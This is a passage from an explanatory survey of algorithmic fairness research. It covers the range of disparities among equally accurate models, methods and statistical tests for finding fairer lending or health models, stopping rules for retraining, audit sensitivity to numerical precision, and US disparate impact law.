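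Results on the other two datasets also depended on the model class. The Adult dataset contains census records for 32,561 people, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Within the 20% tolerance, scoring systems with fewer than 20 terms always predicted high incomes more often for men, but some of them favoured women when the measure was equal opportunity. On the COMPAS data, decision diagrams with up to four decision points could predict reoffending less often for African-American defendants than for everyone else, by 10 percentage points at the 1% tolerance and 34 points at 20%. The five-term scoring systems described earlier all predicted it more often for African-American defendants, by at least 18.7 points.

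Exact answers take a lot of computation, so Langlade and colleagues kept the training samples small. They allowed each run an hour on 16 processor threads and restarted unfinished runs up to five times, using solutions to stricter versions of the problem as starting points.

Gillis and colleagues apply exact optimisation to linear credit models. Their method minimises a disparity such as the largest difference in false negative rates between any two groups, where a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. The alternative's false negative and false positive rates must not exceed those of the lender's current model, because these two rates determine profit in a simple lending task. The alternative must also be a single fixed model instead of a randomised one. The method either returns a fairer model, which they call discovery, or proves that no linear model meets the conditions,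 which they call refutation. The inexact search that FaiRS uses in practice can find a fairer model but cannot provide such a proof. Gillis and colleagues found fairer alternatives on real consumer finance datasets.

Limiting each of the two error rates separately can narrow the range for some measures but not others. In the example of 100 loan applicants, ten errors of any kind allowed true positive gaps from −40 to +40 points. If at most five errors can be wrong refusals and at most five can be wrong acceptances, that range shrinks to −20 to +20. The range of the selection gap stays at −20 to +20, because both kinds of error affect it.

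### Listing every model

An auditor who lists the whole Rashomon set also learns which disparities are typical. According to Langlade and colleagues, other researchers have done this for rule lists and sparse decision trees, using branch-and-bound methods. The main limitation is the number of models to find and store.

*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) presents such a method for rule sets, which predict "yes" for anyone who matches at least one rule. The method scores a rule set by its error rate plus a penalty for each rule, and keeps every set that scores below a ceiling. It builds larger sets by adding rules to smaller ones. Adding a rule cannot remove a false positive, because the person still matches the old rule. So every larger set must score at least as much as the smaller set's share of false positives plus its penalties.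 Suppose the ceiling is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1 per rule. If two rules already produce false positives for 35% of people, every set that extends them scores at least 0.55, and the method can discard them all.

With 30 candidate rules there are about a billion possible rule sets. On each of four datasets, the method found all the good ones in less than a tenth of a second. There were 21 for COMPAS and 2,807 for a credit dataset. A search without this shortcut took more than eight hours on three of the datasets and had not finished after 12 hours on COMPAS. Sparse trees are somewhat easier, because their structure lets the search discard more candidates. For either class, the number of good models grows so quickly as the ceiling rises that a complete list eventually becomes impractical.

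Ciaperoni and colleagues draw a random sample instead. Their algorithm uses random conditions, such as "an odd number of rules from this list", to divide the possible rule sets into cells. Each condition splits the rule sets roughly in half. The algorithm lists the good rule sets in one random cell and picks one of them. This guarantees every good rule set nearly the same chance of being picked.

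One study tested sampling on a COMPAS Rashomon set of 1,409 rule sets, measuring disparity between men and women. Samples of 10% gave accurate estimates of the median, the quartiles and the largest disparity. Estimates of the smallest disparity were less reliable, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a fairer alternative. If only one model has the smallest disparity, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. The experiment is better evidence about sampling than about the range at high accuracy. In one COMPAS Rashomon set plotted in the study, accuracy runs from 56% to 65%, while predicting "no reoffending" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time.

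### Deliberate search and arbitrary picks

Dai and colleagues work out how much fairness a developer gains by searching for it rather than picking an accurate model arbitrarily. They use the largest possible Rashomon set, in which a "model" is any assignment of yes-or-no predictions to the people in a dataset. They first estimate each person's probability p of a positive outcome. The most accurate prediction is "yes" if p is above one half and "no" otherwise. Changing a person's prediction from the most accurate one reduces expected accuracy by w/N, where N is the number of people and w = |2p − 1| is the person's weight. If the tolerance is a drop in accuracy of t, the weights of everyone whose prediction changes can add up to at most N × t.

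For 1,000 people and a tolerance of half a percentage point, the total weight of the changed predictions can be at most 5. Someone with a 55% chance of repaying has a weight of 0.1, so the model can change predictions for 50 such people. If everyone had a 95% chance, each weight would be 0.9, and the model could change only five predictions.

To shrink the selection gap, the algorithm changes "yes" to "no" in the group with the higher selection rate, or "no" to "yes" in the other group. Each change reduces the gap by one divided by the size of that person's group. Starting with the lowest-weight people in each group is best, so the algorithm only has to decide how to divide the allowance between the groups. It finds the exact minimum gap in little more time than it takes to sort the people by weight, although finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general. For gaps in true and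 false positive rates, the algorithm comes within an amount proportional to 1/N of the minimum.

For the arbitrary pick, the researchers use Gibbs sampling, which produces random draws by updating one person's prediction at a time. It starts from the most accurate predictions and visits everyone in random order. If changing a person's prediction would keep the total within the limit, a coin toss decides whether it changes. Otherwise, the person keeps the most accurate prediction. The researchers run 500 passes to remove the influence of the starting point, then save one model every ten passes, for a total of 950 at each tolerance.

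| Dataset | People | Disadvantaged group | Accuracy lost when deliberate search removes the selection gap | Predictions changed in a random model at a 2-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | women | 0.4 points | 12% |
| Adult | 46,443 | women | slightly over 2 points | 7% |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | people over 60 | under 0.5 points | 5% |

Random models were far less fair than those found by deliberate search. On German Credit with a 2-point tolerance, the fairest of 40 random models would typically have a selection gap 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. Deliberate search removed the whole gap with a tolerance of 0.4 points.

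Random changes to a model's predictions usually have little effect on the selection gap, the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, because they mostly cancel out. If a model accepts half of each of two groups of 500 people, and each prediction then has a 5% chance of changing, about 50 predictions will change, but the gap will typically move by only about 1.4 percentage points. If someone instead picks 50 changes that all push the gap in the same direction, it moves by 10 points. Random changes would move it that far less than once in a billion times. In groups 100 times as large, the typical random movement falls to 0.14 points, but deliberately changing 5% of predictions still moves the gap by 10.

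The fairest model in a set is always at least as fair as an average one, so the finding here is the size of the difference. Two features of the design make that difference larger than a lender should expect. First, the deliberate search is equivalent to setting a separate cutoff for each group, and a model that does not use group membership may be unable to make the same changes. Second, real models do not change predictions independently for each person. Dai and colleagues also trained 1,000 logistic regressions with random settings at each tolerance. On the Heritage Health data, picking the fairest of these worked better than picking from random assignments, probably because a linear model changes its predictions for similar people together, so the changes cancel less.

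Many developers look for fairer models by retraining with different random seeds, which is also a form of sampling. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ask when a developer can reasonably stop. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the expected reduction in disparity from training one more model. The developer stops when this limit falls below a threshold based on the cost of training a model and the value placed on lower disparity. On several credit and housing datasets, the gain fell to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, and in some cases was tiny after fewer than 10. This result concerns a particular training procedure, and the models that procedure usually produces may be far from the fairest in the range. Hays and colleagues suggest that a firm could then search elsewhere in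 its development process.

### Whose predictions change

Dai and colleagues also derived the probability that a random model in the set gives a person a different prediction from the most accurate one. In a large dataset it is:

flip probability = 1 / (1 + e^(Cw))

The constant C depends on the dataset and gets smaller as the tolerance increases. Someone whose two possible outcomes are equally likely has a weight of zero and a flip probability of one half, the highest possible. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is roughly true of German Credit, C is about 6.4 at a 2-point tolerance. A person with a 60% chance of repaying then gets a different prediction in about 22% of models, a person with a 70% chance in 7%, and a person with a 90% chance in fewer than 1%. At a tolerance of 0.1 points, the person with a 60% chance gets a different prediction in about 0.3% of models.

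On German Credit, deliberately searching for the fairest model concentrated the prediction changes among women. At the tolerance where the selection gap disappears, the fairest model changed 11.6% of women's predictions and 3.3% of men's, while a random model changed 6.2% and 5.1%. Women are the smaller group in this dataset, so each change among them has a larger effect on the gap.

### What sets the width

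A larger tolerance widens the range, but with diminishing returns. The first changes add little loss because they affect people whose outcome probabilities are close to 50%, and each later change adds more. With evenly spread weights, the number of predictions that a deliberate search can change grows with the square root of the tolerance, so raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points only doubles that number. The number of models in the set grows much faster. For N people it is roughly B^N, and on German Credit B rises from 1.16 to 1.32 between those two tolerances, which produces the enormous increase described earlier. Almost all the models in a large set are therefore close to the loss limit, and the number of models is a poor guide to the width of the range.

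In the Taiwanese data, the model class affected the range more than the tolerance did. Raising the tolerance from 1% to 20% widened the range for 15-term scoring systems from 0.22 to 0.37. Decision diagrams with seven decision points had a range of 0.47 at the 1% tolerance, although that tolerance was relative to the best diagram. Limiting scoring systems to nine terms cut their range at the 5% tolerance from 0.26 to 0.08. Reducing the diagrams from seven decision points to four hardly changed their range, because each decision point can combine many features and is at least as flexible as a whole scoring system. An auditor therefore learns little from the number of terms or decision points without also knowing what each one can do.

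Noise in the outcome also widens the range, because more people then have probabilities near one half, and changing their predictions has little effect on expected accuracy. The average weight was 0.50 on German Credit and 0.74 on Heritage Health, which helps explain why the same tolerance allowed more than twice the share of predictions to change on German Credit.

Small samples can make the range look wider than it is, because very different models may match in accuracy by chance. Small samples also make the ends of the range unstable. For 15-term scoring systems at the 1% tolerance, the upper end averaged 0.059 across the five samples, with a standard deviation of 0.099.

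Group size also affects the range, because each changed prediction moves the gap further when the group is small, as in the lending example. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* shows that group sizes and the base rate restrict which combinations of accuracy and selection gap any classifier can have, however rich the model class. An auditor can calculate these limits before training a model.

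## How sure can an auditor be that a fairer model exists?

A disparity measured on a sample is an estimate. When an auditor compares many models, the one with the smallest measured disparity is usually less fair than it looks, because part of its advantage comes from the particular people in the sample. To claim that a fairer model exists, the auditor has to show that the advantage would hold for new people from the same population.

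### How much of the advantage is luck?

Suppose an auditor measures selection gaps on 500 people from each of two groups, and a model selects about half of each group. The standard error of its gap is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.032

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 6 percentage points on either side of the measured gap.

Two models tested on the same people share much of this error, because they agree about most of them. If they disagree about 10% of the people in each group and have the same true gap, the difference between their measured gaps has a standard error of √(0.1/500 + 0.1/500) = 0.02, or 2 points. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and any two of them disagree about 10% of people, the fairest-looking one will have a measured gap of about 6.5 points on average, although it is no fairer than the others. On a new sample, its expected measured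 gap is 10 points. With 5,000 people in each group, luck would reduce the smallest measured gap by only about 1 point.

A firm that picks the model with the best fairness figure on one sample may report a gain that does not carry over to new data. In 2024 Black, Gillis and Hall called this D-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that reaches statistical significance. A firm can do this without intending to mislead anyone, because searching for a fairer alternative involves picking the fairest of many models. The remedy is to measure the chosen model's fairness on data that was not used to choose it.

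### A test on people the search has not seen

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, turn this remedy into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that no model in a permitted class improves on the current one. A model counts as an improvement if it meets three conditions:

accuracy in group A > (1 + Δ_A) × current accuracy in group A

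accuracy in group B > (1 + Δ_B) × current accuracy in group B

size of disparity < (1 − Δ_F) × current size of disparity

"Accuracy" can mean any goal of the organisation, including profit. If all three Δs are zero, the new model must be strictly better in every respect. Setting Δ_A and Δ_B to −0.01 lets accuracy fall by up to 1%. This is similar to the loss tolerance in FaiRS, but it applies to each group separately.

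The test has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Search the training half for a candidate model. Any search method will do, including FaiRS.
3. Test each of the three conditions on the other half. The p-value for the candidate is the largest of the three, so the evidence has to be strong for every condition.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and reject the null hypothesis if the median p-value is less than half the significance level. For a test at the 5% level, the median must be below 0.025.

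The repetition protects against an analyst who wants to find a violation and privately tries one split after another. If ten splits gave independent results, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5% level would be 40%. Splits of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower but still above 5%. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the median p-value over enough splits is harder to manipulate than the p-value from a single split. If the p-values were independent, seven splits would be enough at the 5% level.

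A rejection is evidence that the permitted class contains an improvement and that the search method can find one. Even an inexact search, such as the shortcut FaiRS uses, can produce sound evidence, because the test evaluates each candidate on data from people who had no influence on the search. But the auditor should choose the search method beforehand, since trying ten methods and reporting the one that leads to a rejection would make a chance rejection more likely.

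The test also does not identify a single replacement model, because each split of the data produces its own candidate. Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the search again on all the data to get one. That leaves no unused data for checking the final model, so an auditor who needs to name a specific alternative should set aside another sample at the start.

### A hospital's care programme

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care management programme. The hospital automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile. The data covered 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 were White and 5,582 were Black.

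The researchers measured accuracy by the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, so a more accurate algorithm enrols sicker people. The disparity was the difference in this average between Black and White patients. The candidates were random forests that predicted the number of illnesses and enrolled about the same share of patients. The table gives the lowest and highest results from seven splits.

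| | Hospital's algorithm | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.32 to 6.88 | 7.44 to 7.86 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.02 to 5.27 | 7.25 to 7.43 |
| Disparity | 1.19 to 1.61 | 0.09 to 0.43 |

Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients were sicker than enrolled White patients. The candidate models selected sicker patients from both groups and nearly closed the gap. The median p-value was 0.0001, and the largest was 0.0009.

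The measured disparity fell by 72% to 92%, depending on the split. To find how much of this reduction they could establish, the researchers raised Δ_F until the test stopped rejecting. At the 5% level, they could show a 64% reduction with no loss of accuracy for either group. An auditor should report the 64%, because it allows for sampling error.

The result depends heavily on the definition of accuracy. The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs, whereas the candidates predicted illnesses, which the test also used to measure accuracy. The improvement therefore came largely from a better choice of what to predict, rather than from choosing among near-equal models of the same outcome. When Auerbach and colleagues instead measured accuracy by the health costs of the enrolled patients, the test did not reject the null hypothesis. A hospital that could justify cost as its goal could cite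 that result in response to the audit.

### Comparing a model with every possible rule

The test above works only if the search finds a good candidate. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, avoid the search by considering every possible decision rule that uses the recorded features, including rules that accept some people at random. One rule beats another if its error rates in group A and group B are no higher, the difference between the two rates is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier consists of the rules that no other rule beats, so if the current model is not on it, a better rule exists.

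Suppose half of each group has strong credit files, and 90% of these people would repay. Among people with weak files, 40% would repay in group A and 60% in group B. The lender cannot use group membership. Three of its options are:

| Rule | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only strong files | 25% | 35% |
| Accept strong files and a random half of weak files | 30% | 30% |
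| Accept everyone | 35% | 25% |

All three rules are on the frontier, because lowering one group's error rate would raise the other's. A current model with error rates of 32% in A and 36% in B is off the frontier, because the second rule has a lower error rate for both groups and no gap between them.

With real data, the auditor has to estimate the frontier. Random acceptance makes this easier because it makes the set of achievable error rates convex, meaning that any point on a line between two achievable points is also achievable. A convex set is completely described by how far it extends in each direction, which mathematicians call its support function:

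h(q) = the largest value of q_A × (error in A) + q_B × (error in B) over all rules

Here q_A and q_B set the direction. If both are negative, the rule with the lowest weighted error gives the largest value. The analyst can find this rule without searching through models, because for each combination of features it makes whichever decision has the lower expected weighted error. This requires only estimates of how often accepting or refusing people with those features would be a mistake.

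In the example, the current model's average error with equal weights is 34%, and the lowest achievable is 30%. The gap is larger for every other choice of nonnegative weights, so the current model cannot be on the frontier. An auditor with a finite sample must test whether a gap this large could be estimation error. Liu and Molinari make such tests possible by deriving the sampling distribution of the estimated support function. They also estimate how far the current model is from the fairest point on the frontier.

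The frontier can include rules that are less accurate for both groups than another available rule but make their error rates more equal. This happens when one group has the lower error rate even under the rule that is best for the other group.

In a later working paper of the same title, Molinari (2025) reports that the method also produced alternatives that were both fairer and more accurate than the hospital care management algorithms under study.

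The frontier covers all rules, so an auditor will not miss an improvement because of a weak search, but some of those rules may be unusable. Auerbach and colleagues point out that the frontier method does not handle overall limits on the permitted rules, such as a cap on the number of patients a programme can enrol, whereas their own test does. Liu and Molinari's 2024 draft also used a single loss function for accuracy and fairness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* allows a different loss function for each, so an auditor can combine error rates with selection gaps, and extends the approach to missing outcomes.

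### Why failing to reject proves little

If the test by Auerbach and colleagues does not reject, the permitted class may contain no better model, the sample may be too small to confirm an improvement, or the search may have missed one. If the search missed one, a different search method might lead to a rejection on the same data. Auerbach and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of detecting an improvement approaches 100% as the sample grows, provided the search method reliably finds improvements given enough data. This does not guarantee detection at any particular sample size.

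With 500 people in each group, as in the example, an audit can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose a candidate's true gap is 3 points smaller than the current model's, and the two models disagree on 10% of people. The standard error of the difference is 2 points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the improvement only if the measured difference is at least 3.3 points, which happens about 44% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the auditor would need about 1,400 people from each group in the test half. The full test is harder to pass, because the auditor must also confirm that accuracy has not fallen in either group.

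An auditor who fails to reject the null hypothesis can still report a confidence interval for the candidate's improvement. If the measured improvement is 1 point and the standard error is 2, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. The data are consistent with the candidate being 5 points fairer, so a firm could not cite them as evidence that its current model is the best available. Even a narrow interval around zero would rule out a large improvement only for that candidate, not for other models.

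### When can a developer stop retraining?

A developer has the opposite problem of showing that further searching would have gained little. US law may expect firms to make a reasonable search, but it does not say how many models they must train. Hays and colleagues treat the question as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone pays for each random draw and must decide when to stop and keep the best so far.

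The threshold in their stopping rule is c/b, where c is the cost of training one more model and b is the value the developer places on one unit less disparity. If the best model so far has disparity u, the expected reduction from the next model is:

(chance that the next model's disparity is below u) × (average improvement when it is)

The developer knows neither factor, so Hays and colleagues put an upper limit on each. The average improvement cannot exceed u, because they do not count disparity below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit on the chance of an improvement is:

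1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that this limit holds at every t at once. The developer can therefore check the results after each model and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The formula gives these limits when the best model so far has a gap of 10 points:

| Models trained | Limit on the chance that the next is fairer | Limit on the expected reduction |
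|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 7% | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 points |

These limits are cautious. If the models are independent draws with no ties, the chance that the 61st is fairer than all the previous 60 is 1/61, or 1.6%. The 11% limit is higher because it allows for the possibility that the first 60 were unusually unfair. A developer who assumes that fairer models are rarer than less fair ones can halve the limit on the expected reduction once the gap is small enough.

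Hays and colleagues compared these limits with the true gains on three public datasets covering income, employment and mortgages. They treated each full dataset as the population, drew samples of 3,000 people and trained pools of 5,000 models on each sample. The gain that falls to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models is the true gain, which a real developer cannot observe. A developer using the formula would generally stop tens of models later than one who knew the true gain, and later still with logistic regression or the mortgage data. The extra models need not be expensive, since each one cost about $0.00004 in computing time in these experiments.

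Small gains can still add up. If the next model is expected to reduce the gap by 0.03 points, the next 100 could together reduce it by up to 3 points, though the total would be smaller because the expected gain keeps falling.

In the same experiments, the fairest and least fair models in a pool often differed in fairness by about 20 points on the whole population, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. Lenders often train on hundreds of thousands of records or more, and Hays and colleagues expect lenders' models to vary less.

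A developer sees only the disparity measured on a test sample, so the model that looks fairest has probably benefited from luck. Hays and colleagues assume that the benefit from luck does not shrink as the search continues. Under that assumption, the measured gains overstate the true gains on average, so any upper limit on the measured gain also applies to the true gain. The procedure can therefore show that more retraining would add little, but the developer still needs new data to confirm the chosen model's disparity.

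The guarantee applies to one training procedure, which the developer must fix in advance, so it does not cover developers who use earlier results to adjust later training, as many would in practice. The procedure can be broad, for example choosing at random between random forests and neural networks each time, or so narrow that it returns almost the same model every time. An auditor should therefore ask why the developer chose that procedure as well as how many models the developer trained.

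### The same model with different arithmetic

An audit can give different answers even when the model and the data stay the same. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, records, cutoff and audit code fixed and varied how the computer did the calculations, such as how precisely it rounded numbers before multiplying them. A small change can move a score from just below the cutoff to just above it.

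The tasks concerned income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. The models included two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, that classified people from written records. Strict 32-bit arithmetic on three processors changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions compared with a 64-bit reference. A faster, less precise setting changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another. Only 38% of the people whose decisions changed on either processor had them changed on both. In the main analysis, changes in arithmetic alone never reversed an audit's verdict.

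Changes that reduce the computing resources a model needs had larger effects. In the employment task, switching the larger language model to 8-bit numbers raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54%. The selection gap between men and women fell from 5.67 to 4.17 points, below the audit's limit of 5, so the model passed the audit it had previously failed. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cutoff so that the 8-bit version selected as many people as the original, it failed again. They do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer.

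At the cutoffs fixed in advance, changing the numerical settings reversed a pass-or-fail verdict only when the sampling interval included the audit's limit. In those cases the sample was already too small to settle the question, so sampling error is the greater concern for most audits. Numerical settings matter most when an audit reports only a pass or a fail and the result is close to the limit. They could also distort a comparison if a lender runs its model with 8-bit numbers and the auditor runs the alternative at full precision. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare the settings before scoring anyone, and report how the verdict varies across them separately from sampling uncertainty.

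### Models that change after the audit

A comprehensive audit can take several months, and the company may want to replace its model in the meantime. An earlier proposal dealt with this by requiring the updated model to give the same predictions on a set of audit cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this set has to be so large that the model can hardly change.

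In Ajarra and Basu's scheme, the company tells the auditor which class of models the update will come from. The auditor also receives a random sample of cases with the current model's predictions, but does not need to know how that model works. The auditor uses the sample to estimate the selection gap, then looks for models in the new class with the same gap. A "weak" audit finds one such model, and a "strong" audit finds all of them. Ajarra and Basu prove that, with enough data, both audits are possible for every finite class, but not for every infinite class.

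The models that a strong audit finds have the same disparity but may differ in accuracy, the reverse of a Rashomon set. An update that preserves the disparity can therefore invalidate a finding that a fairer model exists. In the earlier example of six models, Q was a fairer alternative to a benchmark with a loss of 0.200. If the company replaced the benchmark with a model that had the same disparity and a loss of 0.196, a 1% tolerance would limit the loss to about 0.198. Q, with a loss of 0.202, and the other four alternatives would all exceed that limit, so the auditor would have to search again.

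## Does a fairer, equally accurate model make a disparity unlawful?

A fairer, equally accurate model does not by itself make a disparity unlawful, but under US disparate impact law it can defeat a firm's main defence. Disparate impact is discrimination, intended or not, in which a practice that applies the same rule to everyone disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims in employment and housing. In lending, the federal regulator decided in 2026 that the statute does not allow them, and civil rights groups are challenging that decision in court.

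### Three steps and two uses for the disparity range

Three federal statutes matter most: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employment, the Fair Housing Act for housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for credit. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes three steps that are broadly similar under all of them:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact, for example that a lender's model approves a smaller share of Black applicants.
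2. The firm justifies the practice. Title VII requires "business necessity", while the traditional test in lending is whether the practice "meets a legitimate business need".
3. If the firm succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

The first step concerns only the model in use, so the disparity range is not relevant there. The range can help test the firm's justification. In the earlier example of six models, a lender could hardly call the benchmark's 12-point gap necessary when a model with a 3-point gap performed almost as well. The plaintiff could also propose that model as the alternative. The upper end of the range matters much less, because a firm cannot defend its model by showing that other models have larger gaps.

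A plaintiff with such a model still needs evidence that it would reduce the disparity, because courts reject speculative alternatives. This is another reason to name one tested model instead of a mixture. Under Title VII, the employer must also have refused to adopt the alternative. Cost matters too, though the law is unclear about how much. Courts have rejected expensive alternatives, especially when the benefit was uncertain. But in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) identified alternatives that would all have reduced the lenders' revenue when it took action against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota over dealers' interest-rate markups.

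None of the three statutes covers pretrial risk scores such as COMPAS, so calling its disparity "unjustified" is not a legal finding under any of them.

### The argument for a duty to search

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that firms should have to look for fairer models before they deploy one with a disparate impact. The argument has four premises:

- For almost any prediction task, many models perform equally well.
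- These models differ in disparity, so a less discriminatory one almost always exists unless the firm happens to have picked the best.
- A disparity is not necessary if reasonable effort would have uncovered an equally good model with less of it.
- Firms can search more easily than plaintiffs, because they have the data and already compare many candidate models for accuracy.

A firm's justification should therefore include proof of a reasonable search for a fairer model. If the firm found one and rejected it, it would have to explain why. Plaintiffs could still offer an alternative that the firm overlooked.

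The premise about disparity is the weakest of the four. Equally accurate models can make different predictions without reducing the disparity, and a firm's model may already be near the low end of the range of disparities among equally accurate models in its class. The paper accepts that a search may not reduce the disparity much. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the duty would require firms to search for a fairer model, not to find one.

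The premise about necessity has mixed support in the case law. After the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court instead said the plaintiff could show an alternative after the employer had justified its practice. Congress wrote this sequence into Title VII in 1991. Even so, federal guidelines from 1978 tell employers to look for alternatives when they validate a hiring test, and an appeals court in 2006 still treated the lack of alternatives as part of the employer's burden. In housing, a 2013 federal rule required plaintiffs to prove that an alternative existed, partly so that neither side would have to prove a negative. A duty to search for alternatives therefore has precedents, but it would change the law.

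The monitoring of Upstart's lending model shows why it matters who searches for a fairer model. The monitor tested every subset of the model's input features and tried different training settings. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor needed most of two years to find viable alternatives, and the company replaced its model before the monitor could recommend one. An ordinary plaintiff would have less data and no cooperation from the company.

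### Cost, endless searches and the use of race

Firms may object that searching for a fairer model is expensive. The paper considers only equally accurate alternatives, which may be a stricter test than the law requires, so the remaining costs are those of finding and running a different model. A firm that already tunes its model's settings automatically can add a measure of disparity for little money. Collecting new data costs more, but it can also improve accuracy and pay for itself. Some changes need no new data. Researchers reduced the disparate impact of models that select tax returns for audit by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. The paper argues that firms should spend more when the disparity is more severe.

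Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest an easier first step, in which a firm compares different families of models for fairness and accuracy before tuning any of them. Most of the team work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, and they demonstrate the method on federal mortgage data from 2021. It would suit a small lender, but the lender cannot tell from a handful of models how close it has come to the smallest disparity possible among equally accurate models.

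The proposed duty requires a reasonable search and a record of why the firm stopped. This addresses another objection, that the search would never end because there is always one more model to try. A firm that only retrains the same kind of model could cite the stopping rule by Hays and colleagues as its reason for stopping.

The hardest objection is that choosing a model for its results by race may itself be disparate treatment. US law also prohibits disparate treatment, which includes making decisions on the basis of a protected attribute, and in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in college admissions. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* replies that the Court decided that case under the Equal Protection Clause, which does not apply directly to private firms. It adds that a developer who compares finished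 models' results across groups makes no decision about any individual because of their race.

That reply is weaker for methods that use group membership during training, and the paper concedes that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. FaiRS is such a method, although its finished models need not take group membership as an input. A lender that deployed a FaiRS model would take more legal risk than one that compared finished models. An auditor who uses FaiRS only to produce evidence makes no lending decisions, but the lender could reply that it could not lawfully have built the alternative model.

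### Why measured performance cannot define an alternative

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that measurements on existing data cannot establish that a plaintiff's model is a real alternative, even if it looks fairer and equally accurate. For example, a court might measure accuracy on the lender's development data, where repayment is known, and the selection gap on people who applied after the model's launch. If no two applicants are identical, a rule could accept exactly those people in the development data who repaid, and everyone who applied later. That rule would have perfect accuracy on the development data and no selection gap among the later applicants.

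No court would force a lender to use that rule, but it differs only in degree from an ordinary model that has memorised its training data. For example, a model that copies the outcome of the most similar past case is always right about the cases it was trained on.

Developers test a model on data they have set aside to check that it hasn't just memorised its training data. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court has no such data, because the plaintiff could have used all the available data to find the alternative model. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as a model that is "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller selection gap. If both models come from the same class, comparing their measured results is usually enough. If a plaintiff offers a complex neural network in place of a simple logistic regression, the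 court also has to judge whether the network would do as well on new applicants.

A court might be able to compare the two models' selection gaps on unused data by withholding the newest applicants' records from the plaintiff until the plaintiff had submitted a model. Comparing accuracy would be harder, because repayment can take years to observe and whether refused applicants would have repaid remains unknown.

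Judging a firm by data from after the launch could also be unfair to it. Suppose two models look the same during development and the firm picks one arbitrarily, but data from later applicants shows that the other has a smaller gap. The firm could not have known this, and a plaintiff with hindsight could pick whichever model turned out better. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should use only the earlier data to decide whether the firm did something wrong. However, using all the data would give the most accurate projection for deciding which model the firm should use from now on. A court that wants a single definition for both decisions has to choose which data to use, and Laufer and colleagues leave that choice open.

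### When does accuracy force a gap?

A firm might argue that it cannot reduce the gap without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this must be true. They measure a model's value to the firm by its utility:

U = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

The number λ is the weight the firm gives to false positives. Let group 1 be the group with the higher base rate, BR₁. The groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with good and bad outcomes. The threshold is:

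U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Some rule with no selection gap achieves at least the firm's current utility if and only if that utility is at or below U*.

Take two groups of 500 applicants, where 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would repay, and let λ be 1. Across both groups, 500 people would repay and 500 would not, so both terms in the square brackets equal 1:

U* = 1 − 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8

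A perfect rule would have a utility of 1 and a gap of 20 points. Refusing 100 good applicants in group 1 would close the gap but reduce the true positive rate to 80%. Accepting 100 bad applicants in group 2 would also close it but raise the false positive rate to 20%. Either way, the utility would be 0.8 and the error rate 10%. In this population, a lender whose model has an error rate of 10% or more cannot claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable.

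Above the threshold, some gap must remain. The paper's printed formula for its size is a mistake, because it gives a utility instead of a gap. The correct formula follows from the proof. Let m stand for the smaller of the two terms in the square brackets, which is the utility lost for each unit by which the gap shrinks. A firm that needs a utility of U can give up 1 − U, so:

smallest gap = (BR₁ − BR₂) − (1 − U)/m

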